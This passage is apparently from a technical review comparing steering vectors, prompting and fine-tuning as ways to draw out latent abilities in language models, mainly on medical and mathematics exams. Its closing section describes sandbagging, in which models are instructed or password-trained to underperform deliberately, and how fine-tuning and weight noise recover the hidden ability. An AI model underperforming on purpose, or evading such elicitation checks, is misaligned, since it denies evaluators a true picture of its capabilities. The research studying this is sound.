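The choice of vector does matter. On MMLU medicine, the specialist's vector raised Llama's score by 5.2 points, while a vector extracted from Llama itself by the same method raised it by only 2.0. Replacing the classifier with a simple difference of averages lowered Llama's MedQA score to 42.6%. These results don't show that the successful vector carries medical knowledge. The method contrasts medical topics with other topics and never uses right and wrong answers.

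Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, translated activations between models more directly. They fitted a map between a teacher model's and a student model's activations on the same questions. Maps fitted on factual questions failed completely on arithmetic, which suggests that each kind of task needs its own map.

For each question, though, their method mixes the teacher's translated activation on that question into the student's, or replaces the student's activation entirely, instead of steering with a fixed vector. The teacher may therefore be supplying the answer. The reported success rates of 14% to 50% on TruthfulQA count only questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, so they would be the same even if the method made all of the student's correct answers wrong. Each rate is also the best of 128 settings for that pair of models.

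### Role features on reasoning questions

The strongest evidence that role vectors work better than role prompts comes from tests of arithmetic and everyday reasoning. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "mathematics" or "quiz".

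The researchers compared 1,000 questions from each dataset with and without a role prompt. The role was a mathematics teacher for arithmetic and a quiz contestant for general knowledge. They picked the 15 features that the role prompt strengthened most and combined them into a steering vector. They tested it on three exams with three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, giving each model zero, one or four worked examples.

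Steering beat the plain prompt in 25 of the 27 combinations and tied in the other two. It beat the best of five role prompts in 17 of the 27. The size of the gain depended heavily on how poorly the model did without steering. These are Llama-3.1-8B's percentage scores on CommonsenseQA, an exam with five options per question.

| Worked examples | Default | Role prompt | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
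| None | 31.9 | 27.3 | 39.8 |
| One | 66.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| Four | 72.2 | 73.7 | 72.7 |

The vector raised the score by eight points when the prompt had no examples, but four examples without the vector raised it by 40. The model clearly had the ability to answer, but the default prompt didn't bring it out. One likely reason is the test format. The researchers cut off each answer after 150 tokens, and when the prompt had no examples, they had GPT-4o find the final answer in whatever the model had written. A vector that makes the model reach its answer sooner would therefore raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

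With four examples in the prompt, steering usually gained less than a point. These gains were small and almost never negative, a pattern that could also come from choosing the steering settings on the test questions. Role prompts sometimes did much better than steering. On arithmetic word problems without examples, Gemma-2-9B scored 37.5% by default, 45.1% with steering and 75.3% with the best role prompt.

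Llama's eight-point gain on CommonsenseQA depended on the steering direction. It became a loss of about one point when the researchers skipped the five highest-ranked features and used the next ones down. But the top feature for that exam mainly makes words such as "quiz", "trivia" and "answers" more likely, so it may help by cueing the model to answer a quiz question.

An arithmetic example from the paper suggests a more useful effect. The problem is to find how many packs of DVDs someone can buy with $93 if each pack costs $107 before a $106 discount. The unsteered model ignored the discount and divided 93 by 107, while the steered model subtracted the discount first and correctly answered 93. If this is typical, the vector makes the model more likely to work through a problem in steps. That would be a real gain in competence on these exams, though not in knowledge of a professional field.

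### Twenty-nine ways of steering on MedQA

Liu's May 2026 study of MedQA gave steering a good chance to succeed because it targeted mistakes that the model often avoids. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If at least six attempts at a question were right, Liu labelled the long wrong attempts "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong attempts. The model clearly has a latent ability to answer these questions correctly.

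The default prompt already told the model it was a medical expert and asked it to think step by step, so any gain from steering would have to come on top of both. This is a much harder test than the other studies used.

Liu extracted vectors by taking the average activations at the end of correct attempts and subtracting those at the end of wrong attempts at the same questions. Using the same questions should remove most differences in topic and difficulty that could distort a vector. A linear classifier could tell correct attempts from overthinking ones with 81.5% accuracy, so the activations contained information about success.

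Liu then tested 29 configurations on the 1,273 test questions (or 1,175 of them for the vectors taken from classifiers). The table shows representative results, along with two methods that don't use a fixed vector.

| Method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vector matched to the type of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| Matched vectors at three layers | +0.2 |
| Matched vectors at five layers | −1.6 |
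| Vectors taken from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | +7.4 |

No fixed vector reliably improved accuracy. Results were similar with Qwen2.5-7B, where nine configurations changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, matched vectors made no difference to accuracy and the shared direction lowered it by 7 points.

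No single result rules out a small effect. For the matched vector at one layer, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.4. Liu calculates that if the true gain were 2.5 points or more, the chance of seeing all 29 configurations near zero would be below $10^{-15}$. That probability is far too low, because the calculation assumes the configurations are independent, but they share a model, a set of questions and closely related vectors. Together, the results make a large gain unlikely, but a gain of a point or two is still possible.

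The vectors changed 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu reran to record the full text. In two of these conditions, steering turned right answers into wrong ones 2 to 3.6 times as often as it turned wrong answers into right ones.

Liu also checked that the steering code worked by using it on refusals. Of 50 borderline requests, the model refused 4 by default and 9 with the setting that increased refusals most. Steering toward compliance had no clear effect. The test was small, and refusing is an easier task because the first few words can establish a refusal, while a medical argument has to stay coherent for hundreds. Still, the increase in refusals makes a simple coding error an unlikely explanation for the null result.

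### Why the medical vectors failed

Liu's explanation is that the direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer at all. To measure this, Liu extracted one vector for each of three kinds of error: overthinking, wrong medical facts and faulty logic. The specificity of a vector $v$ is the share of its squared length that lies outside the average of the three, $\bar v$:

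$$s = \frac{\lVert v - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar v}\, v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Specificity is 1 when a vector has nothing in common with the shared direction and 0 when it lies entirely along it. The error vectors averaged 0.119, so about 88% of each was a general "correct versus incorrect" direction. The refusal vector's specificity was 0.999.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the average included the error vectors but not the refusal vector. When Liu added the refusal vector to the average, its specificity fell to 0.851 and the overthinking vector's rose to 0.335. The refusal vector still scored higher, but one vector that worked and one that didn't are not enough to show that specificity predicts success.

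Experiments that removed a direction give better support for entanglement. Erasing the overthinking direction from one layer's activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. When Liu erased ten random directions, one at a time, on 300 questions, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average. So the model seems to use the overthinking direction, or something closely tied to it, when it answers correctly.

These exams are also noisy. Individual random directions changed the score by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, so on a test of a few hundred questions, a random direction can produce a gain as large as many of those reported for expert vectors.

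Entanglement doesn't fully explain the results, however. A specificity of 0.119 means the error vectors are almost parallel to the shared direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.94. Yet steering with matched vectors had almost no effect, while steering with the shared direction lowered scores by 12.1 points. Differences in when and how Liu applied the vectors probably matter too.

An edit that depends on the activation can in principle avoid some of this damage. Liu trained a small neural network to move activations from overthinking attempts toward the average for correct attempts, while leaving activations from correct attempts mostly unchanged. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, with 140 answers corrected and 104 spoiled. The gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.025), but it is smaller than the variation in the default score, which ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between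 runs, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### What repeated sampling recovered

Part of the 7.4-point gain from majority voting follows from Liu's definition of overthinking questions. The model usually gets these questions right, so a vote will correct them. The vote fixed only 18.6% of the other errors. But the overall gain on the test questions is real and shows that the model had latent ability worth several points that the fixed vectors did not bring out.

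Prompting did no better than steering. Liu tried ten prompt variations, including examples that gave only the answers, and the best raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

The model's activations were still useful for identifying good answers, even though adding the corresponding steering vector didn't help the model produce them. Liu trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether an attempt was correct, then used it to pick the best of several. With three attempts per question, this reached 70.6%, compared with 69.2% for a majority vote, though the difference could be chance.

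Liu's null result covers a narrow range of cases. The study concentrated on one kind of reasoning failure in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its vectors contrasted correct with incorrect attempts rather than physicians with other people. Liu also extracted the vectors from attempts sampled at temperature 0.8 but mostly tested them at 0.1, where the direction for correctness is noticeably different. This mismatch is probably not the main problem, because steering at 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions. Steering might work differently on a larger model, or on a failure that is set at the start of the answer instead of developing over several hundred words.

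## Trained steering vectors compared with fine-tuning

Trained vectors, which an algorithm adjusts so that the model gets more answers right, have raised maths scores almost as much as full fine-tuning has. A large part of the gain comes from writing the answer where the grading program checks for it and from choosing words less randomly. The rest seems to come from skill that the weights already supported. No comparable experiment has tested whether trained vectors help in a field such as medicine, where many answers depend on separate facts.

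### One vector per layer on mathematics

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of a model and left all the weights unchanged. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside the LaTeX command that draws a box around the final result, and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

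For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters and full sets of weights in the same way. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on GSM8K, measured on 500 test questions with eight attempts each. The first three models listed are base models, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
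| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors and full fine-tuning both raised the score from 66.03% to 87.22%. Vectors trained on GSM8K also raised the same model's score on MATH, which has harder problems, from 32.5% to 48.5%. This was slightly above the 46.7% from full fine-tuning.

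The trained steering vectors scored five to seven points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K in the three base models. LoRA closed between 52% and 84% of that gap in the table from Sinii and colleagues, although they write that it always closes the gap.

In several cases the vectors beat full fine-tuning. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.4% on MATH with vectors and 44.5% with all its weights retrained on the same problems. Full fine-tuning can change the model far more than the vectors can, so its lower scores probably reflect poor training settings. The researchers tried only a narrow range of settings and list this as a limitation.

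They conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the base models, on the working assumption that a vector can amplify only what a network already contains. That assumption is not generally true, since a trained vector can store text the model has never seen. It is more plausible here because the vectors transferred from GSM8K to MATH, which memorised answers would not do.

### How much of the gain is format

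A score of 0.63% on grade-school word problems is far too low to reflect a model's arithmetic ability. The scoring program counted only boxed answers, and a base model is unlikely to box its answers.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same three base models under more forgiving grading. A judge model decided whether each answer was correct, and its verdicts agreed closely with human grading. The table compares the two studies' GSM8K scores, in per cent.

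| Model | Untrained, boxed answers only | Untrained, graded by a judge | With vectors, boxed answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 45.6 | 70.4 |

If the judged scores are the right baseline, the vectors added between 6 and 25 points instead of 51 to 73. This estimate is rough because the studies used different prompts and sampling methods, but most of the apparent gain probably did not come from better mathematics.

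The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a similar weakness. Sinii and colleagues raised the model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to about 86.8% through training, but the ExpertSteer study measured 86.8% for the same model with no steering or training.

Random sampling may explain part of the difference. In their follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six harder maths exams. It averaged 11.7% when sampling at temperature 1.0 and 21.5% when always choosing the most likely token. Trained vectors at every layer raised the sampled score to 25.8%, so switching off random sampling without the vectors gave about 70% of the same 14-point gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three scores were 14.3%, 24.8% and 42.9%, and switching off sampling gave just over a third of the gain.

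The cleanest test of the format problem is to grade the same answers in two ways. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and asked them to put the final answer after four hash signs. A strict program read only what followed the hash signs. A lenient one did the same, but took the last number in the response if it found no marked answer. The table shows scores in per cent and the gain from lenient grading in percentage points.

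| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Lenient gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | +4.1 |

For the smallest Qwen model, a 64-point gain shrank to under five points. Rewording the prompt, with no training, raised the model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. Human graders checked three of the settings, and in each the gain in strict score was larger than the gain in correct answers. The training lasted only 100 steps, so a longer run might have improved the mathematics more.

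Training on mathematics also produces format gains on other exams, including exams in other subjects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, including MMLU. Four released models with about 7 billion parameters gained an average of 22.5 points over their base models under standard grading programs, but only 4.0 points when the same responses were graded by a single program that read both boxed and unboxed answers. Pooled over all the comparisons, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain.

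The size of a format gain depends on the grading program. On 500 school science questions, training raised the score by 30.6 points under two programs that read only boxed answers. For the same responses, the gain was 1.0 point under a program that also accepted letters in the text, and the score fell by 1.8 points under one that looked for a line beginning "Answer:".

Training a model to use one answer format can also make it worse at using another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after four hash signs in 95% of responses when asked to. After Chang and colleagues trained it to box its answers, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. The model would then score lower on an exam that used the hash format, even though it had not lost the ability being tested.

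### Evidence of gains beyond format

Format explains only part of the gains from training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that rewarding a small Qwen maths model for putting its answers in a box, right or wrong, improved its MATH-500 result by about 29%. But when the reward was for correct answers, accuracy on some exams kept rising after the use of boxes had levelled off.

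Lyu also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only about 2% of its reported gain came from formatting. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked it to. With a single model of that size, we can't tell whether the difference comes from scale or from the training method.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to remove the advantage of task familiarity by briefly training every model on the benchmark before testing it. Each model trained first on one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark questions without the answer key, earning a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. The papers that introduced the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported an average lead of 27 points over the base model. After the benchmark training, that lead almost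 disappeared.

The earlier fine-tuning may still have taught more than format, because the short course is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics and may have given the base model the same real improvement that the other models already had. The result does suggest that this improvement takes little training and almost no outside information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on solutions written by a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

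Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5, which responds unusually well to almost any training on mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models performed about 60% better without the chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) describes work in which Qwen2.5 improved even when the rewards were random, while the same methods failed on Llama and OLMo models. A result found only on Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

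### Single layers and related models

A trained vector can work at a single layer. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a time and measured average accuracy on the six maths exams. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vectors were at middle layers and reached about 40%, compared with 42.9% for vectors at every layer and 43.8% for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best single vector reached 24.7%, compared with 25.8% for vectors at every layer and 26.4% for full fine-tuning.

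A single vector at one layer can therefore raise a score a lot, so extracted vectors may fail because they point in the wrong direction. Most layers gave similar results, but two adjacent late layers in the Qwen model reached only about 21%. The researchers traced this to the normalisation step just after those layers.

The vectors at different layers did not seem to be copies of one "reasoning" direction. As the effect of an early vector passed through the model, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. At each of two middle layers, the researchers also trained a new vector that had to be perpendicular to the original, and neither scored as well as the original.

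Some vectors also work in related models. The table shows how much a full set of vectors helped when Sinii and colleagues moved it from one model to another. A value of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the second model's own, and 0 means they didn't help.

| Vectors from | Used in | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its instruct version | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its instruct version | 0.55 |
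| Llama-3.1-8B | Its instruct version | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its base version | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.34 |

Vectors from the maths model made the general model worse, which suggests that they don't contain mathematical knowledge of their own. A vector seems to adjust a particular model's existing computation, so it works only if the recipient still computes things in much the same way. Some of the successful transfers may also be transfers of format, since these scores again depend on where the model puts its answer.

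### Rewards and demonstrations

The experiments described so far trained models on rewards for their own attempts. The other common method is supervised training on demonstrations, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions written by people or by a stronger model. The two methods differ in how much information they put into the model.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests a very small version of LoRA that adjusts the model's weights using fixed random matrices multiplied by a few trained numbers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes in total) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while training 13 numbers on demonstrations raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with demonstrations. Training on demonstrations required updates 100 to 1,000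 times larger to match the results of reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that a reward contains at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the solution worked. A demonstration also contains the writer's wording, layout and order of steps. Supervised training tries to reproduce all of it because the data doesn't mark which parts made the solution correct.

Twenty-six bytes are too few to store the relevant mathematical knowledge, so the model must have had it already. Morris and colleagues suggest that only the model's style had to change, for instance toward longer solutions. "Style" here goes beyond surface style, because it includes working through a problem in more steps.

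The size of the 15-point gain is also uncertain. In a second experiment, the same untrained model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The gains on harder exams were larger, from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on questions from the AMC, an American maths competition. These baselines come from another paper, so differences in setup could account for some of these gains too.

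### A base model guided by a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues tested more directly what the two kinds of training add. They studied nine reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, and the base models they came from. Four learned through reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series), four learned from demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, learned both ways. The researchers tried to reproduce each reasoning model's performance by steering its base model, in four steps.

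1. They collected about 430,000 sentences from each reasoning model's solutions and averaged the activations within each sentence. A very small sparse autoencoder then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning behaviour, such as breaking a problem into parts or doing a calculation.
2. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions and marked each place where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. The autoencoder labelled each of these places with a behaviour.
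3. For each behaviour, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, set the strength.
4. To answer a new question, both models read the text as it grows. Where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes that token. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a behaviour, and the base model chooses the token with that behaviour's vector added.

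The clearest comparison uses one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two reasoning models that score about equally well. Scores are in per cent.

| Reasoning model learned from | Exam | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| Rewards | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Demonstrations | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |
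| Demonstrations | MATH-500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Across three maths exams, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained on rewards. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained on demonstrations. The four models trained only on demonstrations average 8.5% in the paper's table, and including QwQ-32B raises the average to 11%.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while demonstrations teach it new ones. The contrast is large and hard to dismiss, but the paper also acknowledges that its vectors may just be bad at capturing what demonstrations teach, which would produce the same low numbers.

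A judge model graded these answers, so the hybrids did not gain merely by putting them in a box. But Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion-parameter version (71.5%) and the 14-billion one (77.3%). A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so its default output probably understates its ability. Some of the 94% of the gap that the hybrid recovered may therefore come from getting the model to answer the question properly.

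### Whether the reasoning model does the work

The main objection to the hybrid is that the base model relies throughout on a model that can already solve the problem. The reasoning model checks every token and determines where to intervene and which behaviour to induce. Its solutions also served as the training targets for the vectors and their strengths.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that the steering carries too little information to produce correct answers token by token, since in the successful hybrids it affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens, with at most 15 vectors to choose from.

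That argument doesn't work as stated, because sparsity alone doesn't rule out substantial help. Suppose steering affects 50 of a solution's 500 tokens. Each choice among 15 vectors carries almost 4 bits, so 50 choices carry about 195 bits, and the positions of the steered tokens add about 230 more. A three-digit answer needs only 10 bits, though the base model is unlikely to use the vectors as a code for the answer.

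Changing a few tokens can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning chose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing a similar number of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices removed the trained model's advantage.

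At these places, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing when the base model's first choice is wrong. In the hybrid, a disagreement between the two models warns of such an error.

Control experiments partly separate the effect of the vectors' direction from the effect of their timing. For two pairs of models, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. When the researchers kept the timing but used random vectors of the same size, accuracy fell below that of the base model. With real vectors for randomly chosen behaviours, recovery dropped to between 20% and 28%. Timing is therefore not enough by itself, and the direction of the vector matters. With real vectors at random positions, the larger model still recovered 28%, while the smaller one did slightly worse than its base model.

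A stronger test would train the selector on the base model's activations alone. If the base model then improved without the reasoning model, its own activations would also have to contain the timing information. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors come close to this test, because they recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning with no outside timing signal and with the same vectors added at every token. The later layers presumably determine where the added vector has an effect, much as a threshold does.

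### A direction the base model cannot use

A base model can represent something without being able to act on it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model interrupts its solution with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. The paper uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from demonstrations, and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

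Both models read the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations from a short stretch of text about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, then subtracted the average over the full solutions. The vectors from the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often, and worked about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction did not directly make the word "Wait" more likely, so its effect depended on how later layers processed it. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

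Venhoff and colleagues' results for the same two models fit this account. Their hybrid scored 44.0% on GSM8K, compared with 45.6% for the base model and 94.3% for the reasoning model. The base model apparently lacked some mechanisms that the demonstrations had added, and steering it toward the right representations did not supply them.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. They measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", and did not test accuracy. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the increase was much smaller than with the real vector.

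Even so, the result is another reason not to treat a clear "physician" or "correct diagnosis" direction as proof of latent ability.

### Domain fine-tuning and imitation

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can teach a model new behaviour, but it can also make the model sound more capable than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover well, because the models had learned ChatGPT's style more than its factual accuracy.

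DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a counterexample, since it also learned from a stronger model's output but kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's comparison. The difference probably comes from what the demonstrations contained. DeepSeek-R1's solutions show each step, and the tests covered the same kind of problem as the training. ChatGPT's answers contain the result and the tone, but often little of the process that would help with a different question.

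Medical models usually learn instead from further training on biomedical text, such as research articles. Many of the reported benefits of this training disappear under a fair comparison, even though it should be a good way to add knowledge. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against the general models they came from.

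They used separate validation questions to choose the best prompt for each model, and counted only statistically significant differences. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, worse in 56.7% and about the same in the rest. Most also failed to improve consistently on medical knowledge tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned both members of each pair on training questions from each exam. The medical models were now 1.6% more accurate on average on medical knowledge, but still had no advantage on clinical notes. That advantage is only about as large as the gains reported for many steering vectors, even though some of the medical models had been trained on large collections of research papers.

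Their earlier paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), explains how other studies found larger benefits. The medical models looked considerably better when the researchers chose a prompt that suited the medical model and used it for both that model and its base model, or when they skipped the significance test.

These results don't rule out adding medical knowledge through training. The general models may already have been trained on much of the same literature, in which case the extra training contained little new information. The medical models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer general models quickly overtook some of them. On a public leaderboard of medical exams, the general model Llama-3-8B scored higher than a medical Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

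A newer result also suggests that general models contain more medical knowledge than their default answers reflect. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing real hospital cases from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Base models did poorly when tested directly, but after the same short training used earlier for mathematics, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. The training included only one case with a known diagnosis, so it could hardly have taught them much medicine.

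This is the closest evidence to a test of trained vectors in medicine, but the short course of training changed the model's weights rather than a steering vector. A trained vector might do as well. Comparing the two methods would be straightforward, because the same rewards could train either the weights or a vector.

### What weight changes can add

Fine-tuning can make a change that depends on what the model is reading. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A vector added at that point gives

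$$Wx + v$$

while LoRA gives

$$Wx + A(Bx)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices. The vector $v$ is the same for every input. The LoRA term is zero when $B$ finds nothing relevant in $x$ and large when it does.

LoRA can learn to supply the main side effect of a drug released after the model's training data ended whenever that drug is named, without changing answers about other drugs. A steering vector that pushes toward the same side effect does so on every question. Later layers could limit the push to the right questions only if the weights already connected the drug with something that distinguishes it, and for a new drug, training gave them no basis for that connection. A trained vector has room to store a few such facts, but applying each one only to the relevant question is much harder.

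Mathematics hardly tests this difference. A model can solve thousands of word problems with a handful of procedures, working out each answer from the numbers in the question. A vector that makes the model write down and check its steps therefore helps with nearly all of them. In medicine, the model may be missing a different fact for each patient. Reasoning can help it recall a fact it has stored, but the model can't work out a drug's side effects from the text of the question.

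Gains in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. In Lyu's results, models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics improved at it but gained only about four points on exams of science and general knowledge once a single program read all the answers. Those models had no training in the other subjects, so they might gain more from rewards on medical questions. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics, and the reasoning behaviours that Venhoff and colleagues found lean heavily toward calculation.

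The maths results also vary with what a model learned earlier. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and suggest that the Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems. The performance of a vector trained on medical questions would probably depend just as heavily on how much medical text was in the model's earlier training data.

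A direct test would be to train steering vectors, LoRA adapters and full weights with the same rewards on the same medical questions, then test each model on two kinds of new question. The first kind would depend on facts that the original model can recall when it reasons or makes several attempts. Trained vectors should do nearly as well as fine-tuning on these. The second kind would depend on facts that appear in the training questions but are too recent for the original model to know. LoRA and full fine-tuning should do better on these if vectors mainly bring out what the weights already contain. The models should write their answers without seeing multiple-choice options, so that a bias toward certain letters doesn't affect the results.

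## Steering tested on models with a known withheld ability

When a steering vector fails to raise an exam score, the model may lack the ability, or the vector may be a poor way to bring it out. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by building a model that has an ability but doesn't show it by default. In such models, changing one value in the activations at a few layers can restore nearly all the ability, about as well as fine-tuning does. These gains are far larger than any that expert vectors have produced on exams, but the ability was already in the weights.

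### Models whose true level is known

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard ways to induce it for study. Researchers either instruct an ordinary model to underperform or fine-tune a model to answer well only when the prompt contains a certain string, called a password.

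Because the researchers know the password, they can measure the model's score with and without it. This lets them calculate the share of the gap that an elicitation method recovers without the password:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with the method} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{honest accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model scores 95% with the password and 5% without it. If steering raises the score without the password to 86%, it has recovered (86 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 90%, of the gap. Nobody can do this calculation for a physician vector on an ordinary model, because the model's best possible score is unknown.

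The calculation makes sense only if the method, whether a prompt or an activation edit, doesn't supply the ability itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translation from French. A model that translates well when told to imitate a professional translator has the ability, but if it needs a French–English dictionary in the prompt, the prompt may be supplying the ability.

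### Fine-tuning and noise in 2024

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could recover withheld abilities in programming, competition mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good solution often restored most of the lost performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the recovery is strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

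MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, a single answer letter contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Poor demonstrations left the model short of its true level, however many the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations but could judge the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still often worked.

In 2024, another group of researchers tried adding random noise to models' weights. They hoped the noise would disrupt the withholding before it damaged the underlying ability, so that a withholding model's score would rise. This often worked on models that had only been told to underperform, but it has done much worse on models trained to underperform.

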